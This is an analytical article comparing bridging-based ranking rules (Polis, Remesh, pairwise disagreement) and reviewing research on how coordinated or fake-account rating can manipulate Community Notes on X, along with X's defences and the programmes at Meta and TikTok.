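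Other bridging systems don't use an intercept. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that more approval should make an item more bridging, and compares two platforms for public deliberation, Polis and Remesh. Polis sorts participants into groups and multiplies the groups' approval rates, while Remesh takes the lowest rate. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other approve of a statement, it scores 0.09 on Polis and 0.10 on Remesh. If half of each group approve, it scores 0.25 on Polis and 0.50 on Remesh. Both rules favour support from both sides, and if the groups are fixed, an extra approval never lowers either score. Remesh's score, unlike Polis's, doesn't change when more people in the more favourable group approve.

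*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied a lowest-rate rule to statements from Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It also used the Community Notes model and kept the statements that passed either test.

Some bridging formulas are not monotone. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compares the lowest approval rate with $p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the approval rates of two groups. The second measure is high when the groups agree, even if they agree in rejecting. If 10% of each group approve, the score is 0.82. If approval in the first group then rises to 50%, the score falls to 0.50.

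Fixed groups are the weak point of the monotone rules. Remesh usually relies on groups that somebody has defined in advance, which X doesn't have for its raters. Polis infers its groups from the votes, so a vote can also change the groups, and the guarantee no longer covers the whole system. Blair and colleagues avoid this with a rule called pairwise disagreement, which needs no groups. It scores item $x$ as

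$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,\,j \text{ approve } x} d_{ij}$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and $d_{ij}$ is the share of all items on which $i$ and $j$ voted differently.

Suppose Ann and Ben disagree on one item in ten, while Cleo disagrees with Ann on eight in ten and with Ben on nine. Leaving out the constant factor, an item that only Ann and Ben approve scores 0.1, and one that only Ann and Cleo approve scores 0.8. If Ben also approves the second item, its score rises to $0.8 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8$. Another approval can only add pairs of approvers, and no pair has negative disagreement. It also doesn't change the disagreement between earlier approvers, because they already agreed on this item. The rule is therefore monotone, so bridging doesn't require the defect in Community Notes.

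Blair and colleagues tested the rule on approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the highest approval rate, 47%, and came first under pairwise disagreement. The Polis rule ranked him 11th of 12 because the groups it found happened to divide voters in a way that hurt him. They also hid most of the votes and simulated how Polis chooses which items to show people. The ranking under pairwise disagreement stayed stable, while the Polis ranking became negatively correlated with its own ranking on the full data.

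This is encouraging, but Community Notes would be a harder case. The tests kept at least 5% of the votes, whereas Goyal and colleagues report that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes. Blair and colleagues' accuracy guarantees also assume that whether someone votes on an item does not depend on who they are, but people on X choose what to rate.

A monotone rule would also leave one side able to block a note. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a post with 4.6 million views that made a false claim about the vote count. People and AI systems submitted over 50 notes to correct it, and X displayed none of them, although they had plenty of ratings. The Polis and Remesh rules would allow the same veto, since both scores fall to zero if one group refuses to approve.

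Even if an item's score is monotonic in the votes on that item, people can still gain by lying about other items. Under pairwise disagreement, Ben can help an item that he and Ann both support by voting against her on everything else. Their disagreement rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, and the item's score rises almost tenfold, although the same two people support it. Raters on Community Notes can disguise their viewpoints in a similar way, because the algorithm infers those viewpoints only from their ratings.

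## How much manipulation Community Notes can withstand

Community Notes infers viewpoints from ratings, so one person with several accounts can make those accounts look like people who disagree. Three studies help measure how much protection the system still offers.

### Getting a weak note displayed

Selvam and colleagues used X's public data up to January 2025, which covered 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. X was displaying 7.9% of those notes. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X and a fifth had interned there, so the team knew the system well but had an interest in how the results looked. They ran everything offline and manipulated no notes on the live site.

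The researchers asked how many extra ratings would lift a note's score above the display threshold of 0.40. They used notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. For each note, they added whichever rating raised the score most, recalculated it, and repeated this until the score passed the threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

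| Notes that score below | Attackers' viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated "Not Helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is 10.7%, which assumes attackers have accounts across the whole range of viewpoints. The simulated accounts reached only about ±0.4, so 7.0% has better support. Each row of the table includes the notes in the rows above it. Nearly all the vulnerable notes in the lower half therefore score between 0.13 and 0.24, and about one in seven notes in that range could be lifted with accounts like the simulated ones. But a low score doesn't prove a note is bad, because the score is the algorithm's own estimate.

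Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about \$30. Nearly all of this pays for ten phone numbers at \$3 a month, because X requires every rater to verify one. The estimate leaves out the work of rating other notes to give each account a history. At the wage they assume, that work could cost more than the phone numbers. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. But an attacker could reuse the accounts on many notes, which would lower the cost per note.

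By the same calculation, a handful of ratings could also push many displayed notes below the threshold. X gives displayed notes a small margin, so in some cases a note disappears only when its score drops below 0.39.

All these figures are for the core algorithm without X's other safeguards, and they leave out any reaction from other people. In practice, a note that appears under a popular post attracts more raters, who may vote it back down.

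### Keeping helpful notes hidden

Truong, Wu and colleagues studied the opposite danger in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They simulated 10,750 raters giving about 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes, with the ratings distributed as unevenly as in X's data, and ran X's published code on the results. Each simulated note has a known true helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes, which nobody can do with real notes.

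The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In the baseline setting, without polarisation, it hid 30–40% of the helpful notes, and a similar share of the notes it displayed weren't helpful enough to qualify. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of hidden helpful notes above 40% in every setting with honest raters.) When raters varied widely in leniency, the algorithm hid more than 80% of the helpful notes. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it displayed were unhelpful.

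A shortage of ratings probably explains part of this. In a separate test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes. That test also used a narrower range of helpfulness, so the comparison isn't exact. Many of the mistakes were also small. In the baseline setting, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than those that deserved to be displayed.

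Truong and colleagues then made some raters mark down any note they recognised as helpful and rate everything else honestly. When about 12% of raters did this every time, without coordinating, every note the algorithm displayed was unhelpful. If these raters marked down helpful notes only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to produce the same result.

A coordinated group that makes up about 20% of raters can hide all of one side's helpful notes by marking down only those notes, with almost no effect on the other side's. Hiding notes can be easier when honest raters are polarised and rate selectively. In the worst combination of the two, 5% of raters were enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes.

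The earlier example of a note with 100 supporters helps explain why a minority can do this. With half the supporters on each side, the note scored 0.60. If 22 of the 100, again split evenly, had rated it "Not Helpful", the score would have been 0.40, too low for X to display it. If ten honest raters had already disliked the note, another 12 would have been enough to keep it from being displayed. A note needs broad support to pass the threshold, so most notes rated helpful pass it by only a small margin.

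These numbers are large as shares of the whole system. X's data contained 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 12% would be about 138,000 people. But the simulation spreads its bad raters across notes at random, whereas a real campaign would send its raters to the notes it wanted to hide. The average note in the data had 71 ratings, so 18 newcomers would make up a fifth of its raters. This fits the finding of Selvam and colleagues that a few ratings can change a single note's status, even though wrecking the whole system would take a very large number of raters.

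Truong and colleagues attribute the breakdown to X's helpfulness filter, but the filter's failure can't be the main cause, because error rates hardly changed when they switched it off. A better filter of the same kind therefore might not help much. The filter removes raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the notes' eventual status. With up to about 12% bad raters, it removed most of them. Above that level, the bad raters shifted the outcomes so far that their own ratings matched. When the bad raters were coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

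The paper describes only the core model and this filter. It doesn't discuss X's detection of accounts that rate alike, the separate check on very active raters, or the check against ratings X has asked for. The breakdown points of 12% and 20% therefore apply to a simplified system, and X's full system may withstand more.

### Giving better raters more weight

Both studies examined a model that treats all raters as equally informative about a note's quality once it has allowed for their leniency and viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater, $\rho_u$, to measure how closely that person's ratings track quality:

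$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u f_n$$

To estimate $\rho_u$, the algorithm subtracts what leniency and viewpoint explain from all of a person's ratings, then compares the remainder with the notes' estimated quality. If the remainder rises by only 0.5 when quality rises by 1, then $\rho_u$ is about 0.5, and that person's ratings have about half the usual influence on a note's score. For people who have rated few notes, a penalty pulls $\rho_u$ towards 1, the value the existing model gives everybody.

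They tested this on 45 million ratings of political notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The trait appears to be real, at least in active raters. They split each person's ratings at random into two halves and measured the trait in each. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

Goyal and colleagues tested how quickly scores settle by taking new notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings and estimating each note's quality from a small sample of those ratings. The weighted model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the core model to reach the same accuracy. They measured accuracy as closeness to the same model's later estimate, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also score well. They therefore repeated the comparison on synthetic data with known quality.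 The weighted model was slightly more accurate when all raters were good and much more accurate when half were bad, but the synthetic data followed the weighted model's assumptions.

According to its documentation on Community Notes' *contributor scores*, X gives more weight to people who are good at predicting which notes will appeal across viewpoints, partly to make manipulation harder. Goyal and colleagues compare their method with the core model alone, so some of the improvement may duplicate what the contributor scores already do.

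Careless and purely partisan raters lost influence under the new model. When Goyal and colleagues replaced 1,000 people's ratings with random, partisan or always-"Helpful" ones, those people's average weight fell to 0.48, while honest raters kept a weight of about 1.

Coordinated attackers were harder to contain. The researchers formed 100 groups of real raters who had at least 50 ratings each and leaned the same way. Every member of a group then rated a set of the other side's best notes "Not Helpful". The table shows the mean squared shift in the targeted notes' scores, with scores measured in standard deviations.

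| Raters per group | Core model | Weighted model | Reduction in squared shift | Reduction in typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% | 16% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% | 22% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% | 17% |

Goyal and colleagues report the reductions in the fourth column. The last column lists square roots, which better indicate how far a score moves. The protection is modest, and they don't say how many notes would have crossed the display threshold.

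### Could a patient manipulator earn the weight first?

Goyal and colleagues concede that someone could rate honestly for a long time and then use the influence they gained to manipulate a few notes. The extra influence is small, because only 1% of raters have a weight above 1.45. But a good record also limits how much weight a manipulator loses. Suppose someone has rated 200 notes honestly and then lies about ten more, all the notes matter equally, and each lie cancels one honest rating. If we ignore the penalty, their weight falls from 1 to $(200-10)/(200+10) \approx 0.90$, so all ten lies count at nearly full weight.

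A manipulator doesn't need to build up a record first, since every new account starts with a weight of 1. Goyal and colleagues suggest starting raters at zero, so that they have to earn influence, as they do under the influence limiter. Goyal and colleagues expect this to resist manipulation better but slow down the scoring of new notes. Community Notes also lacks the limiter's independent check on raters, so a large enough group can shift the estimates of quality that determine everyone's weight.

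### Faster and safer at the same time?

The weighted model settles faster and also moves less under attack because it gives less influence to raters whose ratings carry little information about quality and relies more on the rest. It is therefore more responsive only to some raters, so this result need not contradict the idea that a responsive model is easier to manipulate. Anyone with a weight above zero can still move the score, so a rater who thinks a note is "Somewhat Helpful" but wants it hidden can still gain by rating it "Not Helpful".

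A platform also can't get the full benefit of both faster decisions and smaller shifts from attacks. Suppose 40 attackers join 200 honest raters, making up 17% of the total. If the platform uses the weighted model to decide after 140 honest ratings instead of 200, the same attackers make up 22%, a share about a third larger. That roughly cancels the 22% reduction in the typical shift. X could decide on notes faster with about the same exposure to attack as before, or keep its current speed and reduce its exposure.

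### X's defences

Selvam and colleagues describe several checks that X adds to the core algorithm:

- X looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar ratings. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes depend on them.
- X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the result is too low, the note has to collect more ratings.
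- X's minimum of four "Helpful" ratings from each side does little here, because fake accounts with varied histories can easily meet it.
- X raises the display threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 if many raters attach a specific complaint to the note, for example that it has no sources.

The first two checks work best against accounts that an attacker uses repeatedly, because shared targets and heavy activity become visible over time. Someone trying to manipulate a single note would be harder to catch.

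The most important addition addresses that case. An attacker has to choose which note to rate, so X compares the ratings of people who chose a note themselves with those of people it asked. According to Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, X asks contributors for ratings through notifications and a tab of ten posts whose notes need more ratings. X calculates a second score from these solicited ratings alone and doesn't display a note that scores well overall but much worse among the people it asked.

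Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker who needed ten solicited ratings would need about 1,000 accounts. This would raise the cost of the attack from about \$30 to about \$3,000. The 1% is an example, and the paper gives no figures on how many attacks the deployed check has stopped or how many good notes it has held back.

As described, the check can only prevent a note from appearing. It can't save a helpful note that a coordinated group has marked down, because X hides that note whatever the solicited raters think. The checks that require more ratings or a higher score have the same limit. Discarding the ratings of suspicious accounts can protect against both kinds of attack, and so can the cushion for displayed notes, though it is very small. X's safeguards therefore protect readers from bad notes better than they protect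 good notes from suppression.

### What safety costs in speed and openness

Requiring more ratings delays notes that deserve to appear. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before X displays a note, and by then most people who will see the post have already seen it. A higher threshold would lengthen the delay, and tests that raters are human would discourage some honest volunteers. Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive but would also exclude people who can't pass them. The solicited check avoids much of this delay and exclusion because everyone can still rate freely and X doesn't have to wait for a fixed sample, though a note that fails the check still has to wait or stay hidden.

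X's public code and ratings create a different problem. Selvam and colleagues calculate that anyone could use them to train, for less than \$20, a model that predicts a note's score. They see no way to make this much more expensive without giving up the open data. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's builders says they couldn't simply add up votes when the data and algorithm were public.

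Secrecy would also have drawbacks. All three studies rely on X's open code or data, and Selvam and colleagues' work led directly to a new defence. If X had kept both code and data private, attackers would have found it harder to plan, but outsiders couldn't have measured the weakness or checked the defence.

### Documented cases of coordinated rating

In the best-documented public case, described in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025), a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers tried to hide a note. In March 2025, the X account of the channel, Shadow of Ezra, posted a false claim about drug use by Jacqueline Kennedy. A note correcting the claim gained "Helpful" status about three hours after it was written. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note "Not Helpful", and about 24 hours later the note lost its status.

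The appeal is well established, but CJR doesn't show that the note's status changed because of the subscribers' ratings. Displayed notes attract new raters and sometimes lose their status without a campaign. Checking X's public ratings for a burst of "Not Helpful" ratings after the appeal could help settle the question. The reporters found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another, The General, urged subscribers to mark down notes on the channels' posts. These cases are evidence of repeated attempts to coordinate ratings, but they don't establish how often the attempts succeeded.

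Such appeals don't require fake accounts or any knowledge of the algorithm. If one subscriber in 5,000 had been eligible to rate and had responded, the channel would have supplied 32 ratings, nearly half the number on an average note. Some of those ratings might not have counted, because X looks for accounts that rate alike, and followers of one channel may share a viewpoint.

Other evidence is weaker. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the outlet's investigation of what it calls a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 *Wired* article, based on insiders' claims, about politically motivated down-rating. Neither report establishes how common manipulation is. Indicator also reports that eight AI bots now write half of X's notes, so measurements from 2024 and early 2025 may not describe the current system well.

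Missing notes aren't by themselves evidence of manipulation. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found no displayed note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined before the November 2026 midterm elections. Honest disagreement could produce the same result. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) shows that a system requiring agreement across viewpoints will leave polarising posts without notes more often than others, and finds this pattern in notes about four recent elections, in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. A campaign to hide notes about an election would therefore be hard to distinguish from the system's normal behaviour.

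### Meta and TikTok

Meta's version covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, states that the community, not the company, decides what to write and rate. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the country. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the notes addressed politicians' posts, but that some weren't fact checks, because volunteers behave differently from professionals. This is evidence about what volunteers write, but it doesn't show whether anyone manipulated the ratings.

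The results from X may carry over to Meta, because Selvam and colleagues report that Meta also uses matrix factorisation. They know of no company besides X that has publicly disclosed such an algorithm for fact-checking. Truong and colleagues say TikTok's Footnotes programme also uses the same core algorithm, but note that neither Meta nor TikTok gives outsiders access to its data or algorithm.

Meta's and TikTok's programmes both began small. By late 2025, Meta had reported that it had about 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes and displayed about 6% of them, and TikTok had reported more than 80,000 contributors. With fewer raters per note, a coordinated group would need fewer members to reach the shares of raters that caused problems in the simulations, unless the companies' safeguards stopped it.

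Outsiders can't check whether those safeguards work. A public comment submitted to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews the company's content decisions, criticizes Meta and TikTok for not publishing data on contributors as X does. Without that data, attackers have a harder time working out which ratings would change a note's status, but researchers would also have no public record of the ratings to examine if a Telegram channel asked its followers to mark down a note on Facebook.
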